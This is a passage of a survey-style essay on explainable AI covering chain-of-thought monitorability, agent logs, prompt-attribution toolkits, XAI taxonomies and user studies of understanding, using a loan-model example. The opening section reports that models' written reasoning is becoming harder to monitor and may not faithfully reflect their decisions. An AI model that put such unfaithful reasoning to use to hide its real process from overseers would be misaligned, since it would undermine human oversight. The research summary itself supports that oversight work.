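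Models became more capable without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and also with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the measures of this capability and control imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report, from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

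In the loan example, an early model might need to write out the sum to get the right score. Its successor might compute the score internally and still write out the same sum without needing it. The classification of the written reasoning would then change from part of the process to an auxiliary output, even though the wording and order of the text had stayed the same.

Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output. This made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks is riskier. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that optimising the text directly might make it a less faithful record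 of how models decide, and that optimising only the final answers could have a similar but weaker effect.

### Logs of an agent's steps

An agent's log usually mixes the model's reasoning with records made by the software around it, such as which tool the model used, what input it gave, and what came back. The reasoning has all the problems above, but the records are more dependable because the software writes them as events happen. Suppose the lender's agent looks up an applicant in a credit database, receives "no high debt", and two steps later writes "high debt, so reject". The log shows where the error entered, but not why the model contradicted the result.

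Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of diagnosis with feature attribution in *From Features to Actions*. They first confirmed that attribution works tolerably well on a single prediction. When they slightly altered the text given to a simple classifier that sorted job advertisements into IT and non-IT, the ranking of important words stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation for a small neural network was 0.61.

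Chaduvula and colleagues then collected logs from an agent that handled 50 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 read each log without knowing whether the task had succeeded and flagged six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of earlier information. It flagged lost information in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. The researchers describe this as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, but the study shows only a correlation, not that losing information caused the failures.

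The sample was also small. The percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, which would mean 16 runs were flagged, but another table in the paper gives 28 and 22. Runs flagged for incorrect tool use even succeeded more often than runs without that flag. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that those agents may have been attempting more complex interactions.

For the comparison, they trained a simple model to predict success from the six flags and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked alignment with the user's intent first and lost information second, but it couldn't identify the step where a particular run failed. This result is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers never applied SHAP to the agent, and no method could have found the failed step from six yes-or-no flags that contain no information about individual steps. The experiment does show that a ranking of common faults can't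 replace a record of what happened in one run. Nobody tested GPT-5's diagnoses by changing the suspected step and rerunning the task, so they remain hypotheses.

### Explaining an answer by its prompt

An analyst who doesn't trust a model's account of itself can test which parts of the prompt affected the answer. In *ICX360*, Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) present an IBM software toolkit for this and call the approach in-context explainability. They classify these explanations as local, and as post-hoc because a mechanism separate from the language model produces them.

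They add three more distinctions. Access ranges from only the text of the answer, to the probabilities of its tokens, to the model's gradients or its attention scores, which are internal weights that link one token to another. Input granularity is the size of the pieces that receive a score, from a token to a whole document. Output granularity is whether the method explains a single token or a longer stretch of the answer. The toolkit's three methods all explain phrases or sentences.

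| Method | What it does | Access needed | Pieces of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen | Alters parts of the prompt and scores their importance | Text alone, or token probabilities | Starts with large units such as sentences, then divides some of them |
| CELL | Searches for a small change to the prompt that would change the answer in a chosen way | Text alone | Words or phrases |
| Token Highlighter | Scores each token by the size of its gradient | Gradients | Starts with tokens, then combines them |

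MExGen adapts LIME and SHAP, which explain numerical outputs, so when only the model's text is available, it measures how similar the answer to an altered prompt is to the original answer. CELL's results resemble counterfactuals. Neither method relies on what the model writes about its reasons. In a hint experiment, MExGen could give the hint a high score even if the model's reasoning never mentioned it. It couldn't show what the model did with the hint, and its scores, like those of other attribution methods, would depend on what replaces the altered text.

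### Which label fits

A language model's written reasoning is neither clearly ante-hoc nor post-hoc. It isn't ante-hoc in the way a scorecard is, because the model's structure doesn't force the answer to depend on the text, and it isn't post-hoc, because it doesn't come from analysing the trained model. Any more specific description applies only to a particular model on a particular kind of task. If the model fails without the reasoning and edits to it change the answer, the text is a partial record of the process, and "rationale-based processing" is a fair description. The text is better described as an auxiliary output if the model does equally well without it.

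An explanation requested after the answer counts as an auxiliary output from the start. Its reasons may be true, but the officer should treat them as justifications until a test shows that they affected the decision. The actions recorded in an agent's log are evidence, and a diagnosis built from them later is a post-hoc explanation.

The label also depends on which text people see. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw reasoning from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation in a product's interface. A summary may leave out doubts and changes of direction, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A lender that rents a model may receive only the summary, which can't have contributed to the decision even if the raw reasoning did.

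Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about written reasoning should state which text they examined, which property they claim it has, and which links between the model and that claim they have tested and which they have assumed. For the lender, such a label might read: "Raw reasoning; edits to the debt line usually reverse the decision; not tested for missing causes."

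## Why published taxonomies classify the same method differently

Researchers also disagree about how to label well-established methods. LIME's procedure is public and undisputed, yet one survey classifies it under surrogate models and another under feature importance. Two reviews from 2022 compared existing taxonomies to find out why such conflicts arise.

### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, which he chose as representative without a systematic search. The papers mostly share three distinctions: ante-hoc or post-hoc, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global. Beyond these, he found four approaches to classifying methods.

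| Approach | What it sorts methods by | Whom Speith thinks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Functioning | How a method gets information out of the model | People developing new methods |
| Result | What a method produces | People choosing a method for an application |
| Conceptual | Several separate dimensions, such as stage and scope | People who want an overview of the field, including researchers from other disciplines |
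| Mixed | Stage and access first, then a blend of the other criteria | Newcomers |

The functioning approach classifies a method by whether it alters inputs slightly and measures the change in output, uses the model's structure (such as its gradients), modifies the model's architecture, extracts examples, or combines other methods' explanations into a "meta-explanation". The result approach has only three categories: feature importance, surrogate models and examples. Speith argues that neither approach is enough alone. Altering inputs can produce either a surrogate model or a list of importance scores, and using the model's structure can also produce a surrogate.

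The conceptual approach lets authors add whatever dimensions they need. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) concentrates on whether an explanation is numeric, rule-based, textual, visual or mixed. It then divides each format by the access to the model that a method needs, and only the textual group has no heading for model-agnostic methods. The format affects who can use an explanation, since numbers may suit experts better than laypeople, and text takes time to read when someone has to decide quickly.

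Papers that take the mixed approach usually sort methods into four parallel categories: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. LIME belongs in all four, although the layout suggests that each method belongs in only one. It fits a simpler model, scores features, can display the scores as a picture and explains one prediction at a time. Speith recommends these taxonomies to newcomers because they cover the most important distinctions and many methods, but he warns readers to treat them with caution. His advice about who should use which approach is his own judgement, which he did not test on readers.

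### One method, several labels

Speith also compared how five taxonomies label the same methods. The table shows four of those methods, and a dash means that his comparison includes no label.

| Taxonomy | LIME | TCAV | Integrated gradients | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelov and colleagues | Surrogate model | Concept model | – | – |
| Belle and Papantonis | Simplification | – | Feature relevance | Local explanation |
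| McDermid and colleagues | Feature importance (perturbation) | – | Feature importance (gradient) | Example-based |
| Samek and Müller | Surrogate | Meta-explanation | Local perturbations | – |
| Vilone and Longo | Mixed | Numerical | Visual | – |

For LIME, "surrogate" and "simplification" are two names for the same category. Speith finds "simplification" misleading because it could also mean changing the original model. LIME also belongs to a different category, "feature importance". The linear surrogate for the loan model is a simpler model, and its coefficients are importance scores. "Mixed" describes only the format of the output.

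TCAV's three labels are unrelated, but two are easy to reconcile. "Concept model" refers to the terms of the explanation, such as stripes, and "numerical" refers to its format, a score between 0 and 1. "Meta-explanation" is more doubtful, because Speith uses the term for methods that work on other methods' explanations and not directly on the model, whereas TCAV needs the network's own activations and gradients. Samek and Müller may have chosen the label because a TCAV score combines results from many pictures.

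Integrated gradients uses gradients at a series of altered inputs, so McDermid and colleagues can reasonably call it gradient-based, and Samek and Müller can reasonably file it under perturbations. For DeepLIFT, which compares a network's response to an input with its response to a reference input, McDermid and colleagues are the ones who choose the perturbation label, while Samek and Müller say that it uses the model's structure. Both methods combine altered or reference inputs with access to the network, so a scheme that allows only one label leaves out part of how they work. An auditor who sees integrated gradients listed under "local perturbations" might expect to need only queries, when the method also requires gradients.

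For counterfactuals, the label "local" describes how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers, while "example-based" describes what it consists of, an altered case. Belle and Papantonis list counterfactuals as local in their overview but discuss them in their section on simplification. Placing them under simplification is hard to defend because a counterfactual search doesn't involve fitting a simpler model.

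### After inference or after training?

Søgaard (2022) reviewed ten taxonomies in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* and judged every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys classified four of them inconsistently. Most authors call LIME local, for example, but Das and colleagues call it both local and global.

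Some faults come from putting answers to different questions in one list. Zhang and colleagues list four types of explanation: examples, attribution, hidden semantics and rules. Hidden semantics are part of the model, while examples and rules are forms an explanation can take. Kotonya and Toni have separate classes for attention-based explanations and rule discovery, so rules derived from attention weights belong in both. Other taxonomies use two criteria to answer the same question. For instance, every model-agnostic method is post-hoc, and Søgaard shares the objection that classifying methods by pipeline stage largely repeats the division into ante-hoc and post-hoc.

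He also considers that division itself unsound, because "post-hoc" means different things for local and global methods. For a local method, it means after inference, once the model has produced the output in question. For a global method, it means after training. If a developer pauses training halfway and computes an attribution for one loan application, the attribution is post-hoc in the first sense but not the second, because it comes after inference but before the end of training.

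Some global methods are also hard to classify. Researchers normally train a probing classifier, which predicts some property from a network's activations, after they have finished training the network. If they instead trained it alongside the network during the last pass through the data, it would be unclear whether to call it post-hoc.

The ISO/IEC definition removes the first ambiguity by counting from the end of training or development for every method, although borderline cases such as the probe remain. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) uses a different definition, calling an approach ante-hoc if the same model makes the prediction and the explanation, and post-hoc if different models do. Read literally, this definition would make a counterfactual for the rejected applicant ante-hoc because it comes entirely from the lender's own model, even though an analyst finds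 it by studying a finished model.

### Søgaard's replacement

Søgaard proposes a taxonomy with two dimensions. He keeps the words "local" and "global" but redefines them. A method is global if it includes an inductive function, which is a step that fits parameters v by minimising an objective over the model w and a sample of inputs. The objective might be

ℓ(v(x), w(x))

which measures how far a simple model's output for input x is from the network's. A method without such a step is local. The other dimension is the direction in which information flows. A backward method passes gradients, relevance scores or similar quantities back through the network, and a forward method doesn't.

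| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Reading attention weights | Integrated gradients |
| Global | Probing classifiers | Dynamic sparse training |

Dynamic sparse training removes and adds connections while a network learns, which leaves a sparser network to study.

Søgaard uses his taxonomy to draw conclusions about whole classes of methods. Researchers have sometimes proved that two attribution methods are mathematically equivalent. Søgaard argues that methods in different cells of the taxonomy cannot be equivalent, so anyone looking for more equivalences can search within a cell. He also observes that local methods can always describe a model's general behaviour when applied to many inputs and aggregated.

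Søgaard classifies LIME as local, and it does need only one real input. But it also fits the coefficients of a linear model by minimising an error, which matches his definition of a global method. The classification matters because he concludes that only global methods can be unfaithful, on the grounds that local methods read their quantities off the model. A surrogate can be unfaithful, as the equal-weight surrogate for the loan model was when it got every score slightly wrong. LIME's linear model is also a surrogate, so if LIME is local, then local methods can be unfaithful too.

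Søgaard deliberately leaves out the form of the explanation, because one method can present its results in several forms. He also drops the division into ante-hoc and post-hoc, so a lender can't tell from his taxonomy whether it would have to train a new model. The taxonomy also gives little information about what access a method requires. Reading attention weights requires access to the model's internals, while running a set of difficult test cases requires only its outputs, yet both are local and forward. Some methods also fall into different cells depending on the software used. A counterfactual search is backward if it uses gradients and forward if it only submits queries.

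### Allowing more than one label

Speith instead adds dimensions. His combined taxonomy starts with stage, scope and access, then adds functioning, result and output format. It can also include others, such as the type of input data. A method can have more than one label in a dimension, so LIME is both a surrogate model and a feature-relevance method. He would like a searchable database of methods with these labels and a decision tree for choosing a method.

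Adding dimensions to a taxonomy doesn't remove every disagreement. Speith puts both counterfactuals and TCAV under feature relevance, although none of the five taxonomies he compared gives either method that label. He suggests subcategories to separate the two, since a counterfactual concerns the model's existing inputs and TCAV concerns concepts that the user defines. Sokol and Flach instead group counterfactuals with prototypes as "contrasts and differences".

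Sokol and Flach want each method to have a fact sheet, which they compare to the nutrition label on food. The sheet covers 36 properties in five groups.

| Group | Number of properties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 9 | Scope, computing cost, compatible types of feature |
| Operational | 10 | Audience, interaction with the user, purpose |
| Usability | 11 | Soundness, completeness, actionability |
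| Safety | 4 | Leaked information, stability |
| Validation | 2 | User studies, synthetic experiments |

As an example, Sokol and Flach complete a sheet for LIME, which records details that no single category could hold. They warn that LIME's explanations can vary because the method randomly samples altered inputs. The official software adds more randomness for tabular data. By default, it sorts values into bins, such as age ranges, then picks random values from within those bins to query the model. Another implementation of LIME could avoid this extra variation, so Sokol and Flach ask whoever fills in a sheet to state whether it describes the algorithm or an implementation.

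Completing a full sheet takes a lot of work, and some entries have to be argued for because they can't be measured. Speith objects that with so many dimensions, readers lose the overview a taxonomy should give. Sokol and Flach anticipate this objection and say that people can complete the sheets gradually and read only the parts they need. They think the researchers and engineers who build a method are best placed to describe it, but they also want others to contribute to the sheets and review them, which would help if a designer described their own method too favorably.

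Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, tried to merge the vocabularies. They analysed more than 70 surveys, discussed over 50 in detail and identified terms that meant the same thing. They arranged the resulting taxonomy in the order someone might build an explanation system: define the problem, design the part that explains, then choose measures of quality. They also used the taxonomy to classify more than 50 methods.

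Their taxonomy classifies explanations separately by what they show, how they present it, and which part of the system they explain. Integrated gradients and TCAV both produce feature importance, but integrated gradients explains how the model processes an input, while TCAV explains the model's internal representation, a difference that the label "feature relevance" hides. They call LIME a corner case because it both scores features and approximates the decision boundary. Even so, they label TCAV's form as visual, while Vilone and Longo label it numerical. Either label could be right for a particular display, because a TCAV score is a number that software can draw as a bar.

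Speith's combined taxonomy is probably the most convenient of the three for comparing methods quickly. A team about to deploy a method would learn more from a fact sheet, since instability or leaked information could matter more than the method's category. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy is most useful to someone reading several surveys that use different terms.

### Labels for one loan explanation

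Suppose the lender writes to the rejected applicant: "Your score was 40. Without the high debt it would have been 60, and we would have approved the loan." An analyst found this by resubmitting the application repeatedly, changing one feature each time. The table uses questions from all four schemes to describe this explanation.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Stage | Post-hoc, because the analyst studied a finished model |
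| Scope | Local |
| Access | Model-agnostic, with queries only |
| Functioning | Perturbation |
| Direction | Forward |
| Result | Counterfactual (feature relevance, for Speith) |
| What it is about | How the model processes an application |
| Format | Text |
| Interaction | None, since she can't ask a further question |
| Audience | Applicants without technical knowledge |
| Soundness | Exact |
| Completeness | Removing the debt reverses the decision for two of the four profiles with high debt |
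| Actionability | Useful if she is able to pay off the debt |
| Causality | Concerns her score, not whether debt makes people default |
| Stability | Repeating the search gives the same answer |
| Leaked information | High debt costs her 20 points |
| Validation | Agrees with the formula, but nobody has tested it on applicants |

If the analyst had used gradients to find the same counterfactual, the entries for access, functioning and direction would change, but the applicant would receive the same letter. Those labels matter to the lender's developers but hardly at all to her. She might care much more about completeness, because she can't tell from the letter that a friend with high debt but without a high income would still be rejected after paying off the debt.

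The completeness entry also shows an apparent mistake by Sokol and Flach. They write that basic counterfactuals favour completeness over soundness because each one is specific to one case. But by their own definitions, completeness means that an explanation also holds for other cases, so basic counterfactuals should favour soundness. This counterfactual is fully sound, but it fails for half of the profiles with high debt.

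### Which disagreements are mistakes

A label is mistaken if someone who relied on it would expect the wrong thing from the method. Angelov and colleagues and Belle and Papantonis both leave local and visual explanations out of their model-specific branch. Speith calls this unfounded, and he is right, because many gradient-based methods explain a single output and display the result as a heat map. A developer who trusted either taxonomy would conclude that no model-specific method does this. Discussing counterfactuals as simplification is a smaller error of the same kind, as is the earlier survey's listing of DeepLIFT among the methods for use before training.

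Taxonomies disagree about integrated gradients and DeepLIFT because the categories "perturbation" and "gradient" overlap. Even careful authors can classify these methods differently, and allowing both labels resolves the disagreement. "Post-hoc" is also ambiguously defined, and authors can avoid most of the confusion by writing "after training" or "after the decision" instead.

Most of the conflicts over how to classify LIME and counterfactuals arise because taxonomies serve different purposes. Someone who wants to improve LIME needs to know how it samples and fits its surrogate, while a lender deciding what to print in a letter needs to know that it produces a list of numbers. Whether the redundancy that Søgaard criticises is a problem also depends on the purpose. Overlapping dimensions hinder his proofs about classes of methods, but a lender that has already bought a model benefits from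 seeing a method labelled both "model-agnostic" and "post-hoc", although the first implies the second.

Speith points out that the core dimensions are mostly technical, and that a psychologist might prefer to sort methods by how their results help people understand.

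## What engagement and understanding mean, and how each is measured

Sorting explanation methods by their effects on people requires deciding which effects to count. If the lender gives its loan officers a screen of attributions for every application, an officer may open it often, think hard about it, like it, feel that she understands the model, or be able to predict what the model will do. Each of these can happen without the others, and researchers measure them in different ways.

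| What researchers measure | What it means | Common instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural engagement | Observable use of an explanation | Logs of openings, clicks and inputs tried; time spent |
| Cognitive engagement | Mental effort spent on relating an explanation to what one already knows | Notes, questions and spoken thoughts; ratings of mental effort |
| Satisfaction | Liking an explanation or finding it useful | Rating scales; choices between versions |
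| Self-reported understanding | How well users say they understand | Rating scales, including ratings of confidence |
| Objective understanding | Tested ability to predict, alter or criticise a model's behaviour | Prediction questions, quizzes, fault-finding tasks, learning tests |

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) reviews user studies up to May 2022 and finds that researchers had investigated understanding more than any other effect. Objective tests of understanding included picking out important features, spotting the model's errors and estimating its accuracy. For engagement, Ma lists only one measure, browsing time. The survey also lists time as a measure of efficiency, where less is better. A log of browsing time can't show whether an officer who spends four minutes on the attributions is absorbed, confused or doing something else.

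Ratings of mental effort are just as ambiguous. An officer who reports a high workload may have thought carefully about the model or struggled with a badly designed screen. Trust and reliance are also distinct from understanding, because someone can follow every recommendation of a model whose behaviour she can't predict.

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, propose treating explanations as teaching material. They note that people often ignore AI explanations, much as they do privacy policies, and that explanations that help people learn don't always satisfy them. They suggest agreeing on learning objectives when assessing users' needs, then evaluating the explanation against those objectives. For the loan officers, one objective might be to identify which applicants gain points from a stable job. A learning test would then check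 whether the officers can do this, regardless of whether they liked the screen.

### The ICAP scale

Educational psychologists have a more detailed way to assess cognitive engagement. *The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) classifies it by what learners visibly do, as interactive, constructive, active or passive. The last column of the table applies these four modes to the loan model.

| Mode | What the learner does | Expected effect on knowledge | Loan example |
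|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Receives information | Stores it in isolation | Reads the attributions |
| Active | Manipulates the material | Connects it with prior knowledge | Highlights the largest attribution |
| Constructive | Produces ideas that go beyond the material | Infers something new | Writes down why a job might matter only to some applicants |
| Interactive | Takes turns with a partner, with both being constructive | Builds on the partner's inferences | Debates that idea with a colleague |

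The ICAP hypothesis is that learning increases from each mode to the next. Chi and Wylie illustrate isolated storage with a student who had read about blood clotting. She correctly described platelets forming a scab when asked how a cut heals, but when asked for her own theory, she said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it. A quiz that only required her to repeat the text would not have revealed this theory.

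By these definitions, much "interactive" software supports only active engagement. Choosing an answer from a menu is active rather than constructive because the learner produces nothing new. An officer who picks profiles in a what-if tool is therefore active, even if she tries dozens. Her engagement would be constructive if she wrote down a prediction and a reason before each attempt. A computer agent can count as a partner if its replies address what the learner says, but a user who just agrees with a chatbot's explanations is still active.

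Learners' visible behaviour does not always show how they are thinking. A student who underlines a sentence may be silently explaining it to herself, while another who has to summarise a text may just copy some of its sentences. Chi and Wylie therefore recommend analysing what learners produce. Chi (2018) reports that schoolteachers trained in ICAP during a five-year project had difficulty designing activities that elicited the interactive mode.

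Chi and Wylie developed the scale for students learning school subjects, where the material is usually correct, but an explanation of a model may be wrong. An officer who reasons carefully from the linear surrogate for the loan model may end up with less accurate beliefs about how that model works.

### Three accounts of understanding

In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) treat understanding as knowledge gained from an explanation. They divide it into comprehension (knowing that something is so) and enabledness (knowing how to do something), each of which can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". A learner with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, while one with deep comprehension may notice that it will print "1 bottles" near the end. A learner with shallow enabledness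 can make the song start at 77, while one with deep enabledness can fix the grammar. The two types depend on each other, since complex actions usually require some comprehension.

In the loan example, an applicant who knows that high debt lowered her score has shallow comprehension. If she also knows that paying it off would get her the loan, she has some enabledness. An officer with deep comprehension would know how income and job interact.

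Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, describe understanding through abilities instead, which they group into recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. They do this largely because researchers can't observe a mental representation but can test whether someone predicts an output correctly. They don't deny that understanding also has an internal side.

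Different people need different abilities. The rejected applicant may only need to recognise what "−20 points" means and know how to change the result. An auditor has to assess whether the model is fair, and a developer may have to design a better one. Speith and colleagues add that understanding mainly lets people find out whether a goal such as fairness has been met. Discovering that the model is unfair does not make it fair, but an auditor's finding may help a developer fix it.

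The third account, *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021), classifies systems and is mainly concerned with AI agents that work in teams with people. Suppose a rescue robot decides to search a kitchen. If it doesn't tell its human teammate, its behaviour is incomprehensible. If it does, it is interpretable, because the teammate can try to guess the reason. If it also explains that its sensors show two trapped people there, it is understandable. This sense of "interpretable" is weaker than the usual one, which requires a model whose workings people can follow.

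Verhagen and colleagues say that disclosing and clarifying are things a system does, while interpretability and understandability depend on the user's knowledge. To measure that knowledge, they suggest pausing a simulated mission at random moments and asking the human teammate what the robot will do next and why.

The accounts can classify the same person differently. A broker might notice that her clients get loans after paying off their debts, without knowing why. Buschmeier and colleagues could credit her with shallow enabledness, and Speith and colleagues with an ability to intervene. For Verhagen and colleagues, the model would be at most interpretable to her, because nobody has clarified how debt relates to the decision.

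An analyst who receives only the loan model's formula and works out for herself how income and job interact would pass any test of ability. But Verhagen and colleagues define understandability as knowledge of elements that the system has disclosed and clarified. Read literally, their definition would make the model interpretable to her but not understandable, however much she knew about it.

There is also disagreement about whether understanding can include false beliefs. Buschmeier and colleagues accept that understanding isn't always factual, and mention the earth-centred universe as something people once shared as "knowledge". On a test of abilities, a false belief lowers a user's score if it leads to a wrong answer. The abilities account is the most useful of the three for comparing explanation methods because two research teams can give the same test, but the result depends on which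 abilities they choose to test.

### Testing understanding by prediction

Researchers most often test objective understanding by forward simulation, in which a participant sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a particular change to the input. For example, an officer might see the rejected applicant's profile and score of 40, then predict her score without the stable job, which would be 30.

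A test score by itself doesn't show what an explanation contributed, so researchers can also calculate a gain:

gain = prediction accuracy after the explanation − prediction accuracy before it

The loan model rejects six of the eight profiles, so someone who knows nothing about it and always answers "reject" is right 75% of the time. If she gets every profile right after an explanation, her score rises by 25 percentage points. Some of that gain could come from practice, so a careful study also tests a group that sees the same cases without explanations.

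A user can predict every decision correctly and still misunderstand how the model works. Suppose an officer has learned the linear surrogate, 37.5 + 15I − 20D + 5J, and believes that the model works this way. She predicts all eight decisions correctly. She also answers every counterfactual question about decisions correctly, because any change to one profile turns it into another of the eight. But when a researcher asks whether a stable job would raise the score of an applicant with a low income, she says it would add five points, when it would add nothing.

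The mistake would matter if the lender lowered its approval threshold to 40. The officer would then wrongly expect the model to reject the applicant with none of the three features and the applicant with all three. Both actually score 40. Her perfect result showed that she could predict decisions at one threshold, so the researcher had to ask about the scores themselves to find out whether she understood them.

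### Engagement and understanding together

The grid below is made up for illustration and doesn't come from any published scheme. "Engagement" here means behavioural engagement. Each cell describes a plausible user of the loan model.

| | Low understanding | High understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | An applicant throws away the rejection letter unread. | An analyst reads the formula once and can answer any question about it. |
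| **High engagement** | A customer spends an hour trying the four high-income profiles in a what-if tool, and concludes that a stable job is worth ten points to everybody. | A trainee predicts the score for all eight profiles, checks her answers, and works out that a job counts only with a high income. |

Usage logs would look similar for the customer and the trainee. A quiz would distinguish the two, but it couldn't show that the analyst needed only a minute. The customer might also rate the tool highly and say she understood the model, because every profile she tried fitted her conclusion.

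### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works more deeply than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Participants rated their understanding of devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain how these worked. The effect was stronger for causal systems than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One suggested cause is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that a causal explanation has no obvious end point.

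A list of attributions could encourage the same mistake, because it gives each feature a number but doesn't show how the features interact. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with a model that predicted loan defaults from seven features. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with SHAP values shown as colours, and could load more requests and try invented ones. A moderator guided 40 participants by video call, and another 107 took part online without one.

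Participants rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they also knew the size of each effect and how features might interact.

| Point in the study | Average rating, online | Average rating, moderated |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not asked |
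| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing a description of the model's behaviour | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a prediction test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

In six of the test's eight questions, participants had to give the predicted risk of default within a band of 20 percentage points. In the other two, they had to pick which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Moderated participants got 2.85 questions right on average and online participants 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.9. The moderated group had explored the table for much longer, 9.8 minutes on average compared with 3.8, but got only slightly more answers right. The groups also differed in other ways, since one came from a university mailing list and the other from a crowdworking site.

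Six people thought aloud as they worked. All noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. One remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk but thought this made no sense, having missed that another feature also affected those cases.

The drop in ratings after the test results is weaker evidence of an illusion than it looks. Someone who chose 4 had not claimed to know the size of each effect, so she could fail several prediction questions without having overrated herself, then lower her rating out of disappointment. The moderated group's drop after the writing task is stronger evidence, because nobody had yet told those participants how well they were doing. The SHAP values can't account for all the confidence, since the online group's average rating was already 4.33 before they saw any. Because everyone saw the SHAP values before the only test,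 the study can't show whether they improved anyone's predictions.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Users can also understand an explanation correctly and then infer something that isn't in it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this over-interpretation with 200 people, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw faithful explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of diseases such as diabetes. For each explanation, they judged one statement about information it contained and another about something it left undetermined.

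| Explanation | Information in it | Correct on that information | Information missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface (a plot of how the prediction changes with two features) | Effect of changing the two features | 85% | How important the two features are |
| Feature importance | Importance of each feature overall | 68% | Influence of each feature on one person's result |
| Counterfactual | Effect of one particular change | 53% | How important the changed features are |
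| Model architecture | The model's structure | 50% | Combined impact of the features |

Participants did much worse at noticing missing information. They did best with counterfactuals, out of the four explanation types, but even then 39% recognised that the explanation didn't settle the question. For feature importance and model architecture, participants who misread the explanation were significantly more confident than those who noticed that information was missing.

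Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that explanations that are easy to understand are more likely to mislead. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than decision surfaces or feature importance, and participants misread them less often. But model architecture was the hardest type to understand, and a regression analysis found no significant difference in misreading between it and the two easiest types. The evidence that people over-interpret all four types is stronger than the evidence that ease of understanding is the cause.

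Warning users about everything an explanation leaves out would take too long, because the list is open-ended. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) suggest pairing explanations that fill gaps in each other, such as a local attribution and a counterfactual, but they had not yet tested the idea on users. In the loan example, this pair would not correct the officer's mistake. The attribution gives the rejected applicant five points for her job, and the counterfactual mentions only her debt, so neither shows that a low earner would gain nothing from a job. A second attribution, for somebody with a low income, would help more.

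### How often researchers test explanations on people

Many papers never run the tests that could reveal such mistakes. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts, and 16 of those were off topic. The researchers read the other 237 and found that 128 (54%) had tested their method on people. Those 128 are only 0.7% of all the papers in the search.

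The 0.7% is probably too low, because a paper may report a user study without using those words in its abstract. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five evaluated their methods with users. The samples differ, and the smaller one may be a better guide to papers at those conferences, but by either estimate most papers don't test their methods with users.

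A study with people doesn't necessarily test understanding either. Among the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. In many, participants did little more than say whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Such questions measure satisfaction or self-reported understanding, and the officer who had learned the wrong formula could have answered all of them favourably.

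## What experiments show about engagement and understanding

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested whether people understand a model better when they can see how it computes its output, and whether they understand it better when they can try out inputs themselves. Most of the 199 online participants knew little or nothing about algorithms. The model sorted applicants to a master's programme into four grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", by adding up weighted scores for fifteen attributes such as test results.

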